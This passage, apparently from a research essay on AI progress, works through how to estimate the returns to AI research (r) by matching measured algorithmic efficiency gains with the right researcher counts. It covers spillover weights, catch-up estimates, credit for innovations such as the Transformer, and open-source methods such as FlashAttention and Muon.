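The rows of the table treat each group as if it did all the research. An analyst who thinks that both insiders and outsiders contribute needs the growth rate of the two together. With I researchers inside frontier companies, O outside and a constant spillover weight w, research input is:

E = I + w · O

In a short time, I grows by g_I · I and w · O grows by g_O · w · O. Dividing the sum of the two by E gives:

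g_E = s · g_I + (1 − s) · g_O, where s = I / (I + w · O)

Here s is the insiders' share of effective research. The combined growth rate is the average of the two groups' growth rates, weighted by each group's share, so it always lies between the two.

Suppose there are 1,000 insiders, growing at 0.85 a year, and 100,000 outsiders, growing at 0.15. The insiders' rate is the one Ho and Whitfill use for OpenAI's staff. The other numbers are hypothetical, and the outsiders' rate is somewhat lower than the growth rate of language papers. Efficiency grows at 1.1, as before.

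| Spillover weight, w | Effective outside researchers | Insiders' share, s | Combined growth, g_E | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 0.85 | 1.3 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 50% | 0.50 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 9% | 0.21 | 5.1 |
| 1 | 100,000 | 1% | 0.16 | 7.0 |

Most of the fall in growth happens at very low weights. Giving outsiders a weight of 0.01 moves combined growth halfway from the insiders' rate to the outsiders'. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 barely changes the growth rate, because outsiders already account for 91% of the effective research at 0.1.

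An analyst who wants to know r needs to know whether an outsider counts for a thousandth, a hundredth or a tenth of an insider, but not whether an outsider counts for half an insider or a whole one. Intuition is not much help with weights of a tenth or less. There are ways to estimate spillover weights, but they would need to be fairly precise for weights this small.

With 10,000 outsiders instead of 100,000, the weight would have to be 0.1 to reach the halfway point. Analysts therefore have to choose the weight and the group it applies to together. A weight of 0.01 might be reasonable for everyone who has ever published on AI, but far too low for the few hundred academics whose papers company researchers read most closely.

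Jurgens shows that a long list of authors can include many people who are not regular contributors to a field. Of about 50,600 people who published at the conferences and journals in his dataset between 2015 and 2020, only 5,403 had written at least three papers on language, with such papers making up at least half of their output. Many of the others did good work on other parts of AI, but giving all of them the same weight in a count of language research would be hard to justify.

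### The answer depends on the period

Even with fixed growth rates and a fixed weight, the combined growth rate changes from year to year. In the example, insiders grow 0.7 faster than outsiders, so the ratio of inside to outside research roughly doubles every year. With a weight of 0.01, it starts at 1 to 1 and reaches about 33 to 1 after five years:

| Years from start | Insiders | Effective outside researchers | Combined growth | r |
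|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.50 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 2,300 | 1,200 | 0.62 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 5,500 | 1,300 | 0.71 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 12,800 | 1,600 | 0.77 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 70,100 | 2,100 | 0.83 | 1.3 |

By the fifth year the broad definition gives almost the same r as the narrow one, because the number of insiders has grown 70-fold while the number of outsiders has only more than doubled. Outsiders are no less useful than they were at the start. Five years before the start, there would have been only 14 insiders, combined growth would have been 0.17, and r would have been about 6.5.

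Averaging over the five years would give combined growth of about 0.72 and an r of 1.5. All of these results use the same people, weight and efficiency growth. Estimates that "include academics" can therefore differ depending on whether the data come from a time when academics did most of the effective research.

The formula for r requires steady growth, but the combined input of two groups that grow at different rates never grows steadily. Its growth rate rises over time, so if the Jones equation holds with a constant r, efficiency should eventually grow faster too. For convenience, this example holds efficiency growth at 1.1 throughout, which is not quite consistent with a constant r.

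In real data, measured growth also depends heavily on the period. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) reports that NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, grew from fewer than 100 accepted papers in 1987 to about 4,500 in 2024, or about 0.11 a year. Between 2014 and 2021, the rate was 0.25 a year, according to figures in *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (2025). With efficiency growth of 1.1, r would be about 10 for the long period and 4.4 for the short one.

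Narrow groups may look different only for a while. For example, papers at ICLR, a younger machine-learning conference, grew from 31 in 2015 to 336 in 2018, a growth rate of 0.79, close to OpenAI's more recent rate. ICLR's growth was down to 0.24 in 2022, then recovered to about 0.36 in 2023 and 2024. Anthropic's staff grew even faster during 2023, from 85 to 300, a rate of 1.26. That year alone would put r at about 0.9.

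These growth rates can't last. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* calculates that OpenAI would have 32 billion employees in 2047 if its headcount kept doubling. Once hiring at frontier companies slows, the narrow and broad definitions will give more similar growth rates, although by then AI systems may be doing much of the research.

### Why the number of researchers drops out

r depends only on growth rates, so adding a group that grows as fast as the one already counted doesn't change r. If the 100,000 outsiders in the example had grown at 0.85, like the insiders, counting them in full would have multiplied research input by 101 and left r at 1.3.

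Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026) covers only articles with an English title or abstract, and its sources omit many Chinese journals. These gaps don't bias the measured growth rate if the missing fraction of research stays constant, but if that fraction grows, the data will understate growth and push r up. A fall in coverage from 80% to 70% over five years would lower measured growth by about 0.03 a year. That is small compared with the growth of OpenAI's staff, but it is about a fifth of the total for a population that grows at 0.15 a year.

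Broadening the count lowers r when the added group grows faster than the original one. An analyst who started with DeepMind's staff, growing at 0.34, and added researchers who published at ICLR could find that r stayed the same or fell slightly. Adding Anthropic's staff to a count of OpenAI's would also lower r.

Including open-source developers might also lower measured growth. Stanford HAI reports that uploads to Hugging Face, a site where people share models and datasets, have tripled since 2023. If that took two years, the continuous growth rate was 0.55 a year, faster than DeepMind's staff grew but slower than OpenAI's. Uploads are a crude measure of the number of developers, since one person can upload a hundred slightly altered copies of the same model.

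If the outsiders in the worked example had tripled every year, a weight of 0.01 would have raised combined growth from 0.85 to 0.97 and lowered r from 1.3 to 1.1. Over time r would have fallen towards 1.0, because the faster-growing group eventually dominates any combined count, however small its weight.

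## Whose efficiency gains are being explained?

The last set of calculations divided the same figure, efficiency growth of 1.1 a year in log units for language models in general, by the growth of each of a dozen groups. An analyst may instead want to explain how fast a single company's methods improve, or how fast the resources needed to match someone else's achievement fall (catch-up progress). Different people produce these three kinds of progress, and at different rates.

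The research input should therefore cover the people who produced the measured gains, over the same years. Suppose that g_A describes the gains of group X, but the analyst takes g_E from group Y:

estimated r = (true r for X) × (growth of X's research input / growth of Y's research input)

If X's input grew at 1.2 a year and Y's at 0.6, the estimate is twice the true value.

### The best models from any developer

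The tripling comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They used over 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how much of the improvement came from scale and how much from better methods. They found the eight-month doubling that Eth and Davidson cite, which is 2.8-fold a year, with a range from 1.8 to 5.3. The estimate covers only pre-training, the main training run, and its data end before developers began training models to reason at length, so it is now mostly of historical interest.

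In late 2025 Ho and colleagues made a new estimate with the capability scale described earlier. They assumed that:

capability = k · ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with compute when methods stay the same, and b is the quality of the methods. They found k by comparing larger and smaller models within three families from Meta, because models in one family share the same methods and data. The average k was 0.168. They then calculated that b rose by 0.297 a year among the models that set capability records. The yearly gain in efficiency is exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6-fold.

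The estimated gain varies widely across the three families, from 1-fold to 50-fold, because each family has only four models and k differs between families. When Ho and colleagues estimated k from all models together, the gain fell to 2.7-fold. They think this estimate is biased downward because later models tend to have both more compute and better methods, and the effects of both are attributed to compute. A plain regression gave 20-fold.

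They also looked at the models with the best methods for their time, whether or not these were the most capable, and found a gain of 9-fold a year, with a range from 3 to 40. A small developer with unusually good methods can lead on efficiency without coming near a capability record. An analyst who uses the 9-fold figure should therefore count such developers in full as part of the input, while one who uses the 6-fold figure should count them only as far as their ideas reached the record-setters.

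Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10-fold a year for efficiency gains across all stages of training, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. It argues that replacing the old 3-fold figure with 10-fold should raise r several-fold. In log units the increase is only 2.1-fold (2.30 divided by 1.10), which is still enough to move an r of 0.6 above the threshold.

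The input that matches these estimates is the combined research staff of all frontier companies, plus outsiders at their spillover weight. The leading company's staff alone is too small a group. With the 6-fold gain, the combined staff growth of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (0.57 a year) gives an r of 3.1, while Anthropic's growth alone (0.88 a year) gives 2.0. Both values of r are probably too high because they leave out compute.

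Estimates of this kind often assume that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Epoch AI calls this assumption clearly false and cites an argument by Parker Whitfill that true growth could be up to nine times slower than one such model's estimate. Differences between companies can therefore distort the numerator as well as the denominator.

### One company's own methods

A company could measure its own progress by training models with last year's methods and this year's, and comparing how much compute each set of methods needs to reach the same result. No company regularly publishes such measurements, and Cunningham and colleagues list efficiency growth inside the companies among the biggest unknowns.

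Public evidence is limited. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that the rate of algorithmic progress was "maybe ~4x/year", according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He may have meant the industry rather than Anthropic. Anthropic has also estimated a 3-fold yearly gain from post-training, the work done on a model after its main training run, but Epoch AI notes that the company called the estimate informal and gave no reasoning.

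Another approach is to compare two models from the same developer. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but does far better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. From this and similar comparisons, Epoch AI infers a gain of 2- to 5-fold a year. Dividing by the growth of OpenAI's staff, 0.85 a year, gives an r between 0.8 and 1.9. Here the efficiency gain and the staff growth both describe OpenAI, although the staff figure starts only in 2022. The estimate may also understate the gains from OpenAI's internal methods, since a company has little reason to put its best methods into a model that anyone can download.

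Such comparisons can also mislead in the other direction. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after its Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the training compute, an efficiency gain of about 40-fold a year. But the newer model writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, which makes it more expensive to use despite its smaller size, so higher running costs offset some of the saving in training.

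When the output is one company's progress, the matching input is its own research staff at full weight, plus a lower weight for outside researchers whose ideas reach it, including those at rival companies. Anthropic's researchers, for example, are insiders when the output is the whole frontier's progress but outsiders when it is OpenAI's. An analyst therefore can't use a spillover weight from one calculation in the other without adjusting it.

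### Catching up

After one developer reaches a capability, others usually match it with less compute. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, estimates how fast the compute needed to match a capability falls.

Its author used models released between 2023 and 2025 and an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each score, at 5-point intervals, they picked out the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model and fitted a line through them. The slope of the line gives the yearly reduction in training compute.

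The compute needed to reach a score of 20 fell about 9-fold a year. For a score of 45 it fell about 30,000-fold a year, a figure that shouldn't be taken literally. The median across scores is 16-fold. An average using the author's own weights is 57-fold, rounded up to 60 in the title, but it drops to about 25-fold without the score of 45, so the median is safer. The author's overall estimate is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Ho and colleagues used nearly the same method and got a median of 10-fold and a range from 2 to 400.

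Some of these gains reflect differences between companies rather than progress over time. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, efficiency would improve 240-million-fold in a year. A critic of MIRI's estimate wanted one figure for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini and another for catching up with Grok or Llama, whose developers had spent heavily on compute to make up for weaker methods. The author reran the analysis without Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model. The average fell to 44-fold, and the median stayed at 16-fold.

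The critic also thought the figures were too high because newer models are more likely to be tuned to the benchmarks and to use extra compute when they answer. Even so, the author's and critic's forecasts for the year to September 2026 were fairly close. The author expected the compute needed to reach a score of 65 to fall 20-fold, and the critic expected it to fall about 13-fold.

Followers produce much of this progress, so the input should include them. It should also include the leaders, because followers read their papers, learn from their example what is possible, and sometimes train on their models' outputs (distillation). MIRI deliberately includes distilled models, reasoning that developers will in practice use existing models to build new ones. That is reasonable for measuring catch-up, but it makes a count of frontier staff alone even less suitable as the input.

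### What a mismatch does to r

Suppose a leading company trains a model with 100 units of compute. Over the next year, its own methods become three times as efficient, so it could get the same result with 33 units. Meanwhile, followers match the model with 6 units, a 16-fold reduction. The leader's own methods do not account for the further factor of about five between 33 and 6 units.

An analyst who divides the 16-fold saving by the growth of the leader's staff, 0.85 a year, gets:

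r = ln 16 / 0.85 = (ln 3 + ln 5.3) / 0.85 ≈ 1.3 + 2.0 = 3.3

Only 1.3 of the 3.3 reflects the leader's research. The other 2.0 comes from followers' gains, but the denominator leaves followers out. If the leader's methods had only doubled in efficiency, its true r would be 0.8, and progress from automated research would fade. The mismatched figure would still be 3.3, which would suggest runaway progress.

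The table divides each estimate by the same 0.85, to show how much the choice of output matters.

| Output | Source | Gain per year | Range | r with OpenAI's staff growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, 2012–2023 | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | About 3× | 1.8 to 5.3× | 1.3 |
| Most capable models | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 1 to 50× | 2.1 |
| Models with the best methods | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 9× | 3 to 40× | 2.6 |
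| OpenAI's models | Epoch AI | 2 to 5× | | 0.8 to 1.9 |
| Catch-up, median | MIRI | 16× | 2 to 30,000× | 3.3 |
| Catch-up, weighted average | MIRI | 60× | | 4.8 |

Adding followers to the input does not always lower r. If leaders and followers each supply half of the effective research, and the followers' half quadruples every year, combined input grows at 1.12 a year and the catch-up r is 2.5. If the followers' half grows at only 0.5 a year, r rises to 4.1. Either figure would be a legitimate estimate of the returns to catching up. Such an estimate is useful for predicting how quickly capabilities spread, but it is little help in predicting whether the leaders' progress would speed itself up.

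Published estimates mix different groups of researchers. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) divides efficiency growth of 0.92 by research growth of 0.86 to get an r of 1.07. The 0.86 is staff growth at frontier companies, mostly since late 2022. The 0.92 combines four estimates. The main one uses the prices of running open-weight models (which anyone can download) from April 2024 to November 2025. Others go back to 2012, and one is about computer vision. Frontier companies seldom release their best models for download, so other developers probably account for a good part of the price decline.

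Tadepalli acknowledges that the periods don't match, and reports that uncertainty about efficiency growth affects the result far more than uncertainty about research growth. But the simulation behind this finding only lets research grow between 0.64 and 1.15 a year, which is roughly the range for frontier companies. Language research papers grew at about 0.22. The comparison therefore leaves out most of the uncertainty about whom to count.

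### When good data exist for only one output

One reply is that analysts have to work with the data they can get. Measuring catch-up progress requires only release dates, benchmark scores and estimates of training compute. Measuring frontier progress requires knowing how well older methods would have done with today's compute, which nobody has observed, and companies keep their own measurements private. On this view, a catch-up figure is imperfect but at least comes from direct observation.

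MIRI fairly points out that the main estimate by Ho and colleagues relies on just 12 models to find k. But a method whose results range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold hardly provides good data either. Even a perfect measurement of catch-up would not show how much of the gain came from the leaders' own methods. It might give a rough upper bound on frontier progress, since followers have help that leaders lack, but even this is uncertain because better methods may save more compute at the frontier than below it.

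The practical approach is to choose which efficiency gains to explain, then count the researchers who contributed to them. Analysts have efficiency estimates for the best models across developers and rough staff numbers for the main frontier companies. They can pair the two, with some allowance for outside researchers. The result describes the frontier as a whole, so it says less about any single company than one might want, but it doesn't credit anyone with other people's work.

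Over a long enough period, the frontier's efficiency figure can also approximate a single company's. If a company never falls more than four months behind the frontier, its total progress over five years can differ from the frontier's by only about 7%. The approximation works only if the company keeps up through better methods rather than by buying more compute, and the comparison of Grok 4 with GPT-5 suggests that not every company does. It also doesn't justify counting only the company's own staff, because a company that keeps pace with its rivals for five years has probably learned a lot from them.

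## Where did the methods in today's leading models come from?

Most of the known methods came from companies, and Google invented more of them than anyone else. But estimates of the share that came from today's frontier companies range from about a fifth to almost nine tenths, depending on how researchers assign credit. To make these estimates, researchers take a language model whose developers have described how they built it, list its parts, and look up who invented each one.

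The table gives 14 well-known parts in rough order of invention.

| Part | What it does | Year | Inventors' employer | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Weighs which words matter most at each step | 2014 | Université de Montréal, Jacobs University Bremen | University |
| Adam | Sets the size of each adjustment during training | 2014 | University of Amsterdam, University of Toronto | University |
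| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into fragments of words | 2015 | University of Edinburgh | University |
| Residual connections | Let a signal skip layers | 2015 | Microsoft | Company |
| Layer normalisation | Keeps signals within a steady range | 2016 | University of Toronto, Google | Both |
| Sparse mixture of experts | Runs only part of the model for each word | 2017 | Google, Jagiellonian University | Mainly company |
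| Transformer | Overall design, built around attention | 2017 | Google, University of Toronto | Mainly company |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) | Trains a model on people's judgements of its output | 2017 | OpenAI, DeepMind | Nonprofit (as OpenAI then was) and company |
| AdamW | Improves how Adam keeps a model's internal values small | 2017 | University of Freiburg | University |
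| RMSNorm | Simplifies layer normalisation | 2019 | University of Edinburgh, University of Zurich | University |
| SwiGLU | Changes the calculation inside each layer | 2020 | Google | Company |
| Rotary position embeddings | Tell the model the order of the words | 2021 | Zhuiyi Technology, Shenzhen | Company |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | Divide compute between model size and data | 2022 | DeepMind | Company |
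| Grouped-query attention | Reduces the memory that attention needs | 2023 | Google | Company |

Universities produced five of these parts on their own, including the three oldest. Companies produced all four that date from 2020 or later. These proportions mean little because the list contains famous examples, not a representative sample. A reliable estimate of each group's share would require a rule for which parts to include.

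### Two inventories

Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023), in *Who is leading in AI?*, took their list of innovations from a survey of language model research. They looked for the earliest paper that introduced each innovation, searching only the citation trails of the survey and the models they studied. They credited the innovation to the companies where the paper's authors worked at the time. They also checked which of the ten largest publicly documented language models, as of June 2023, had adopted it.

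This gave Cottier and colleagues 26 innovations. Google had 14, OpenAI five and Meta three. Judging by the authors' employers, DeepMind had two of the other four, Zhuiyi had one, and Nvidia and Baidu shared one. Google owned DeepMind, but Cottier and colleagues count it separately.

Cottier and colleagues also counted adoptions, meaning each use of an innovation by one of the ten models. Google's innovations had 55 adoptions, OpenAI's 19 and Meta's 13. All three companies averaged about four adoptions per innovation, so counting adoptions adds little to counting innovations.

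Universities have no share in these figures because Cottier and colleagues were comparing companies and left out anything that academics had invented alone, such as Adam. They kept those entries in the underlying dataset, Epoch's *Origin and occurrence of LLM innovations* (2023). Chinese firms have a very small share. Only one of the 26 innovations, rotary position embeddings, came from a Chinese company alone. Baidu shared another, training with less precise numbers to save memory and time, but its contribution came partly from its laboratory in California.

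*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) is a later inventory that includes universities. It catalogues 36 innovations in the main training runs of Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and in the earlier models they were based on. Barnett labels 29 of them as industry work and seven as academic. Six of the 36 are Chinese, and DeepSeek developed five of those.

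"Industry" includes many companies that have never built a frontier model. Sorting Barnett's entries by company gives:

| Source of the innovation | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Google and DeepMind | 8 | 22% |
| Meta | 5 | 14% |
| DeepSeek | 5 | 14% |
| Other companies, such as Nvidia and Microsoft | 11 | 31% |
| Universities | 7 | 19% |

By this count, OpenAI, Google and DeepMind invented 22% of the parts, compared with 21 of 26, or 81%, in the list by Cottier and colleagues.

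The missing academics explain some of the gap. Barnett's choice of models explains more of it. He points out that developers tend to cite their own work, and neither Meta nor DeepSeek is in the frontier group here. Excluding everything from those two companies raises the frontier share to 8 of 26, or 31%.

Barnett also includes techniques for spreading a training run over thousands of chips, a speciality of Nvidia and Microsoft. Thirteen of his 36 entries are more convenient ways to do the same mathematics. They save time or memory but hardly change the number of calculations, so they add almost nothing to efficiency as most estimates of g_A measure it. Dropping them changes the shares less than one might expect. The frontier companies then have 6 of 23 (26%) and universities 4 of 23 (17%).

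The university share of Barnett's list has fallen. Academics produced four of the ten innovations from before 2020, but only three of the 26 since. One possible reason is that experiments now need more compute. Those in the original Transformer paper ran on a single machine with eight chips, and Barnett finds that the compute needed for a typical innovation has grown about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that needed almost none. But the frontier companies' share fell too, from three of ten to five of 26, while the combined share of Meta, DeepSeek, Nvidia and others rose.

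### Weighting by compute saved

A simple count gives the Transformer and RMSNorm one point each, although they saved very different amounts of compute.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* has estimates for the most important parts. Its authors trained small models with and without particular innovations, then extrapolated to the training budgets of 2023. They arrive at a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold since 2012. Replacing the LSTM, the standard design before 2017, with the Transformer accounts for 352-fold. The Chinchilla scaling laws account for 3.7-fold, and everything else for 2.6-fold. As shares of the total in log units:

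Transformer: ln 352 / ln 3,360 ≈ 72%

Chinchilla: ln 3.7 / ln 3,360 ≈ 16%

Everything else: ln 2.6 / ln 3,360 ≈ 12%

Google invented the first, and DeepMind, which is now part of Google, invented the second. With this weighting, Google gets at least 88% of the credit and universities get at most 12%.

These numbers are shaky. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), tiny by 2023 standards. The Transformer's advantage grows with scale, so a small error in the estimated growth rate becomes a large error in the extrapolation. Raising or lowering that rate by a quarter puts the total gain anywhere from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold, though the Transformer and Chinchilla still account for most of it.

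In 2024, Ho and colleagues compared 103 Transformer models with 127 others and estimated a much smaller role for the Transformer. They put its advantage at about 7-fold, or 20% of the total gain in log units, but added that this may be too low if the Transformer also made it easier to use more compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites a figure of 60-fold from the same work, which would be about 41% of the total gain.

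Innovations also save less in combination than their separate results suggest. When the experimenters multiplied the savings from each innovation they had tested separately, they got 21.7-fold. When they combined the innovations in one model, the saving was 7.9-fold. That is a third smaller in log units, and there is no obvious rule for deciding which innovations should get less credit.

Weighting by compute can also undervalue methods that make training possible rather than more efficient. Adam reduced compute by less than 2-fold in the experiments, but an engineer would probably not consider it a minor improvement. With the older method that Adam replaced, the experimenters found it almost impossible to scale up a Transformer unless they processed the training text in small batches.

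More seriously, both inventories may miss the main source of progress. Epoch AI thinks most of the gains might come from better training data rather than new algorithms. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared changes in model design from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, a recent open model, with changes in open training data since 2019. They found that data mattered more, but they call it a "naive interpretation" to conclude that most progress from 2019 to 2024 was data engineering.

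None of the 26 innovations listed by Cottier and colleagues concerns choosing or cleaning data, and only two of Barnett's 36 do. If data account for even half of the gains, the shares above apply only to the other half.

### How far back to trace

The Transformer relies on attention, which academics invented. If an analyst gave half of the Transformer's 72% of the credit to the inventors of attention, universities' share would rise from at most 12% to between 36% and 48%.

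Some of these methods can be traced back further. Google's 2017 paper made mixture of experts practical for large language models, but researchers at MIT and the University of Toronto had published the basic idea in 1991. Cottier and colleagues dropped weight decay, the technique that AdamW improves, from their survey because its origin might go back to a Russian mathematics paper from 1943. They also had trouble tracing a variant of layer normalisation. Their survey credited one paper, but Nvidia's researchers cited two others, one of which cited work on computer vision.

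When estimating r, it is reasonable to trace methods back only to the year the efficiency data begin. If g_A covers 2012 to 2023, attention and Adam are part of the progress to be explained, and the 1991 form of mixture of experts is part of the starting point. If g_A covers only the years since 2018, the Transformer is also part of the starting point, and the estimate should give Google no credit for inventing it.

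The Transformer also complicates this rule. Its efficiency advantage over the LSTM was about 77-fold at 2017 training budgets and 352-fold at 2023 budgets. Part of the efficiency gain measured against the LSTM over those six years therefore came from training the 2017 architecture at larger budgets, not from later research.

The number of entries also depends on how finely one divides a paper. Cottier and colleagues list three innovations from a single paper: the Transformer, its division into an encoder and a decoder, and its method of marking word order. Google's 14 innovations come from 11 papers.

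### Who employed the inventors

Layer normalisation had three authors. Two worked at the University of Toronto, and the third, Geoffrey Hinton, worked at both the university and Google. Cottier and colleagues credit the innovation to Google. Dividing the credit equally among the three authors, and Hinton's share equally between his two employers, would give Google a sixth.

Barnett gives each innovation a single label, which also hides joint work. At least three of his industry entries had academic co-authors: LLM.int8(), which lets models run with less memory, and two techniques for large training runs. Counting all three as university work would raise the university share from 19% to 28%. In the other direction, staff from Apple and from Toyota's research institute co-wrote a paper that he labels academic.

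Researchers also take their knowledge with them when they change employers. The 2017 paper on RLHF came from OpenAI and DeepMind, but three of its six authors later worked at Anthropic, which was founded in 2021. Neither inventory lists an innovation from Anthropic, yet it would be odd to conclude from this that its researchers have contributed nothing.

Ho and Whitfill suggested checking whether progress repeatedly comes from the same few researchers. The list by Cottier and colleagues gives some evidence that it does. Noam Shazeer, then at Google, co-wrote the papers behind nine of the 26 innovations, including the Transformer, mixture of experts and SwiGLU. He left Google in 2021 to start another company and returned in 2024, but his absence would have lowered a count of Google's staff by only one.

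### What the frontier companies keep to themselves

Both inventories depend on developers saying what is in their models. Cottier and colleagues left out GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 for lack of information, and Barnett considered only open models. His list also covers only the main training run, so it omits the methods that developers have since used to train models to reason.

The missing innovations probably came disproportionately from the frontier companies, because outsiders usually publish theirs. The inventories therefore probably overstate the outsiders' share, but nobody outside the companies knows by how much. If the frontier companies were using another 36 innovations of their own, as many as Barnett's whole list, their share would rise from 22% to 61%.

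A hidden method may also be a rediscovery of a published one, or a small change to it. So counting the hidden methods in a closed model could overstate how much insiders contributed.

### From shares to spillover weights

If credit is proportional to effective research, the frontier companies' share of the credit is an estimate of s, the insiders' share in the earlier formula for combined growth. The analyst can then calculate g_E without knowing how many outsiders there are. The table uses the growth rates from the earlier example (0.85 a year inside and 0.15 outside) and efficiency growth of 1.1.

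| How credit is assigned | s | g_E | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett's list, equal weights | 22% | 0.31 | 3.6 |
| Weighted by compute saved, half of the Transformer's credit to attention | 52% | 0.51 | 2.1 |
| Barnett's list plus 36 hidden innovations | 61% | 0.58 | 1.9 |
| List by Cottier and colleagues, equal weights | 81% | 0.72 | 1.5 |
| Weighted by compute saved | 88% | 0.77 | 1.4 |

The inventories rule out both extremes in weighting outsiders. A weight of zero is hard to defend because outsiders invented several parts that nearly every documented language model uses. Counting each outsider the same as an insider is also hard to defend, since in the earlier example, with 100 outsiders for every insider, it would imply an s of 1%, far below anything in the table.

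Getting from s to the spillover weight itself requires headcounts:

w = (outsiders' credit / insiders' credit) × (number of insiders / number of outsiders)

With 1,000 insiders and 100,000 outsiders, Barnett's list gives a w of (28 / 8) × 0.01, or about 0.035. The list by Cottier and colleagues gives (5 / 21) × 0.01, or about 0.002. The two values differ 15-fold and fall in the range where r is most sensitive to w.

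An average weight per paper also hides large differences between outsiders. According to *A Bibliometric Review of Large Language Models Research from 2017 to 2023* (2023), the Chinese Academy of Sciences appeared on 205 papers about language models, more than any other organisation and over twice Google's 86. Yet Barnett's list contains no academic work from China. The University of Edinburgh appeared on only 28 papers but produced two of the 36 innovations.

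An inventory gives full credit to whichever group it names, so it can also overstate how much progress would slow if that group did less research. Microsoft's researchers published residual connections in December 2015, but a Swiss group had published a similar technique, highway networks, in May of that year. If either group had not existed, the field might have lost only a few months.

Finally, today's r is probably lower than the table suggests, because the shares are averages over several years of past research and s rises when insiders grow faster than outsiders. An analyst could use only the most recent innovations, but frontier companies are least likely to have disclosed those.

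## Do academics and open-source developers still improve the leading models?

Academics and open-source developers do still improve leading models, at least those just behind the frontier. Some of the largest openly documented training runs of 2025 and 2026 relied on a method that came out of a public contest between volunteers. But few such cases are on record, and companies did much of the work to make the method usable at large scale.

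### FlashAttention

In 2022 academics at Stanford and the University at Buffalo released FlashAttention, a faster way to calculate attention. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) explains that AI chips calculate much faster than they move data to and from their main memory, so they spend a lot of time waiting. FlashAttention splits the calculation into blocks that fit in a small, fast part of the memory, so the chip waits less. Attention runs two to four times faster, and a model can handle texts about four times as long.

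Sanderson and colleagues trained two small models with and without FlashAttention. Training time fell from 106 to 83 minutes for the smaller model and from 484 to 320 minutes for the larger one, but the number of calculations hardly changed. Like the time-saving techniques on Barnett's list, it therefore adds almost nothing to most estimates of g_A. FlashAttention's inventors belong in E for this work only if g_A measures the cost or time of training.

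Its biggest effect may be on the size of models. Gundlach (2026), in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, argues that methods like this one mostly make it possible to train models that would otherwise be impractical. If so, measures of compute savings miss most of its value, as they do with Adam.

Sanderson and colleagues call it a primary algorithm in state-of-the-art language models, but they don't cite any frontier company that reports using it. Muon's use is better documented.

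### Muon

Muon is an optimiser, the part of the training program that adjusts a model's internal values after each batch of text. Keller Jordan and collaborators introduced it in October 2024 in the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest Jordan had founded to see who could train a small language model fastest. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) reports that Muon cut the record from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes.

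Most of a model's values sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. The standard optimisers, Adam and its variant AdamW, scale the adjustment to each number separately. Muon works on the whole matrix of proposed adjustments, M, which one can always write as:

M = U · Σ · Vᵀ

U and V describe the directions in which the matrix would change, and Σ gives the strength of the change in each. Usually a few directions dominate. Muon drops Σ and uses U · Vᵀ, which gives every direction the same strength, so the model also learns from the weaker ones. Finding U and V exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates U · Vᵀ with a short series of matrix multiplications.

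Cunningham and Shetty list three large models whose developers adopted Muon: Kimi K2, with a trillion parameters; GLM-4.5, with 355 billion; and Arcee's Trinity, with 400 billion. The first two come from Chinese companies and the third from a small American one. PyTorch, the software most researchers use to build models, now includes Muon too.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes an even larger use of Muon, to train most of a model with 1.6 trillion parameters on 33 trillion fragments of text, and reports faster and more stable training. It credits Jordan's group and a 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues. By the usual rule of thumb, the training run used over a million times as much compute as a speedrun record. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a refinement that treats each attention head separately (heads are copies of the attention calculation that run side by side). It adds that the developers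 of GLM-5 and Kimi K3 also found this better than the original Muon.

In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Nvidia researchers Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) independently compared Muon with AdamW and with SOAP, another optimiser that works on whole matrices, in models of up to 72 billion parameters. Muon and SOAP consistently did better than AdamW. They also kept working well when the model processed text in batches of up to 100 million fragments between adjustments, while AdamW got worse. Large batches let a developer spread training over more chips, so this advantage matters most to companies with many chips.

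If a frontier company saved as much time as the speedrun did, its efficiency would rise by a factor of 31.4 / 24.9, or about 1.26. That is 0.23 in log units, or about a fifth of a year's progress at the rate of 1.1 used earlier.

However, none of the documented users of Muon is a frontier company. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose too little for outsiders to know whether they use it. Muon is free to adopt and the evidence for it is strong, so they have very likely tried it. But they may already have had something equally good, in which case Muon added nothing to their progress.

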